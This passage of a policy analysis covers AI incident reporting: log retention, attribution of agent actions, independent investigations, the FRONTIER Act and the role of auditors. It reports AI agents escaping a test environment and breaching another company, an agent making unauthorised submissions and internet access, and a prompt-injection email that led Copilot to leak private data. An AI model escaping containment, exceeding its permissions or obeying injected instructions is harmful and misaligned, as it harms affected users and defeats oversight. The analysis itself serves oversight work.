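All of these designs fail if the developer has deleted the logs. Infosecurity Magazine reports that CIRCIA's proposed rule would make companies keep records of a reported incident for two years, but this protects evidence only after someone has noticed the incident. In August, Anthropic found a break-in from January, and in late September it found a visa application that its model had submitted in May. A developer that deleted its agents' logs after 90 days, as many organisations do with their security logs, could not have found either. GovAI recommends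 that governments specify which data frontier developers must preserve.

Storing the records probably costs much less than searching them. At an assumed price of one cent per gigabyte a month, storing the 50 petabytes that OpenAI has been reviewing would cost $500,000 a month, about what the company spends on the review each day. Privacy is a harder problem. MeriTalk reports that participants in a NIST workshop saw a tension between preserving prompts, outputs and records of tool use for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them. NIST plans guidance on logging and forensic evidence but has set no deadlines. As one compromise, the developer could encrypt the records and open them only for a defined investigation.

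The logs also have to record what led to the outcome. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes an attack on Microsoft's 365 Copilot in which malicious instructions that testers put in an email led the agent to leak a user's private information. A log of only the leak would make it look as if the agent had misbehaved on its own, so the investigator needs the email too. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a forum post, proposes that staff spend the first six hours securing logs, recording which model versions were involved and documenting the full sequence of prompts and outputs, before a preferred explanation becomes the official one.

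Attribution means establishing whose agent did something. Hugging Face could not do this on its own in July. GovAI wants governments to require more reliable attribution. For example, developers could register the network addresses their test agents use, or have each agent sign its requests with a code that the developer can verify. But an agent that breaks out may also drop these identifiers, and anyone who steals a model will remove them.

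Requests can fill part of this gap. When a victim reports an intrusion, the regulator can send the time, the addresses and samples of the attacker's code to all ten or so frontier developers, and each can search its logs for a match. American investigators already send banks a suspect's name to check against their records. A developer could still falsely deny a match, but that would be a specific claim that its own records could later disprove.

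Someone other than the developer has to read the records, even when they are complete. According to GovAI, limited voluntary investigations such as the one into the Hugging Face breach produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered. The EU's rules do not require an independent outside investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

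GovAI proposes compulsory independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and wants officials to check that developers carry out their plans to fix what failed. The brief's other proposals, on near-miss reporting and safe harbours, would give the regulator more information. The investigations and checks determine whether anyone can rely on that information. The investigator should be able to choose which weeks and systems to examine. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates aviation accidents but cannot fine airlines, is one model.

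### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would put several of these measures into federal law. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach.

The bill's definition of a critical safety incident resembles the one in the state laws, except that unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model would be reportable even if nobody was hurt. The bill does not define loss of control, but agents leaving their test environment and breaking into another company would very probably qualify. The unauthorised internet access that an OpenAI team saw in late May arguably would too.

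A developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it had occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. The report could be as brief as California's, since it would have to give only the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use, though the developer could amend it. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would have to review every report from a developer and could require more information by regulation. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a developer that failed to report for a month could be fined up to $30 million.

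Under the bill, large developers would also send the under secretary a summary of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The under secretary could order a special assessment by an outside verifier after an incident at a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI over three years. Developers of that size would have to keep assessments and the supporting material for at least five years. This retention rule does not clearly cover the ordinary agent logs in which Anthropic and OpenAI found most of their old incidents.

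By comparison, the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on the same day, would not have covered the breach. It would give companies 15 days to report incidents to the Homeland Security Department, but it applies only to systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during red-teaming or other structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The Hugging Face breach began during such a test of an unreleased model.

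The FRONTIER Act has made little formal progress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action since the bill was introduced and referred to two committees on the same day. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the full House could vote in December.

The sponsors are also still changing the bill. The July version would have stopped states from imposing new incident-reporting duties on developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says this clause is aimed at laws such as those of California, New York and Illinois. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would keep state laws stricter than the federal one in force, but the bill's text had not appeared ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the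 Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that President Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry.

### Auditors and embedded evaluators

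An outsider with standing access to a developer's records can tell the regulator about an incident without waiting for the developer to report it or for officials to ask. The outsider might be an auditor who visits periodically or an evaluator who works inside the company and sees its alerts as they come in.

The FRONTIER Act's verifiers come close to this. Each of the largest developers would have to hire a government-licensed verifier and give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The verifier would report at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the developer at the same time so the developer could not hold it back. If new information overturned one of its earlier conclusions, it would have seven days to say so. If it found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the secretary of commerce within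 72 hours.

However, under the bill, verifiers assess risk management and don't have to pass on every incident they find. A verifier that learned of the German wiki's takeover might reasonably have decided that it did not change any conclusion about catastrophic risk. Verifiers would be a reliable channel for incidents only if the law required them to pass on any reportable incident that the developer had missed or withheld.

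Who receives the auditor's findings matters as much as what the auditor sees. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, suggested in October that outside auditors could report to companies' boards while officials kept the ability to verify compliance. He also said the government was not "just going to sit around and wait" for companies, MeriTalk reported. But if the findings go only to the board, the company still decides whether to tell the government about an incident, and officials still have to ask.

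Auditors have weaknesses too. The developer pays them, and an evaluator who spends years among its staff may come to share their views. Auditors with access can also still miss problems. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had inspectors stationed at the Davis-Besse plant while acid ate through its reactor lid. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, told AP that models become harder to oversee as they grow more powerful.

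What officials can do with an auditor's warning is also in dispute. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of independent verifiers and supports the bill, wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

### The case against combining

Critics can argue that combined systems duplicate work for everyone. A developer might send a notice, answer questions, file a quarterly summary and then explain the same incident to an auditor. Each document needs legal review, and small differences between the documents can look like deception.

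It can also become unclear who is responsible for reporting. A developer may put off reporting a doubtful event because it expects the auditor to see it, while the auditor assumes the developer has reported it and officials assume they would have heard from one of them. Similarly, many doctors in Vermont left the reporting of infectious diseases to laboratories.

Adding an auditor can leave the regulator aware of fewer incidents. Suppose that without an auditor, a developer reports 60% of its serious incidents. If an auditor independently finds half of the rest, the regulator learns of 80%. But if the developer grows careless and reports only 40%, and the auditor finds only 30% of the rest, the regulator learns of 58%, slightly less than the original 60%.

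Lawmakers can address much of this problem by making one party responsible for each kind of event. The developer would remain liable for a late report even if the auditor had already told the regulator, and the auditor would have to confirm that a report exists before treating the matter as settled. The regulator would assign one official to each case. People could still rely on each other to act, but someone would be held responsible if that reliance was mistaken.

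The objection about duplicated work is weaker, because a staged system can take less time than a duty to report every incident in full. If a full account takes 80 hours, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates for its written reports, 100 incidents take 8,000 hours. If developers send a one-hour notice of each incident and officials ask for full accounts of the 15 that matter most, the total is 1,300 hours. The saving disappears if officials ask for full accounts of every incident, so a regulator should have to state what information it already has and why that isn't enough before it sends another question.
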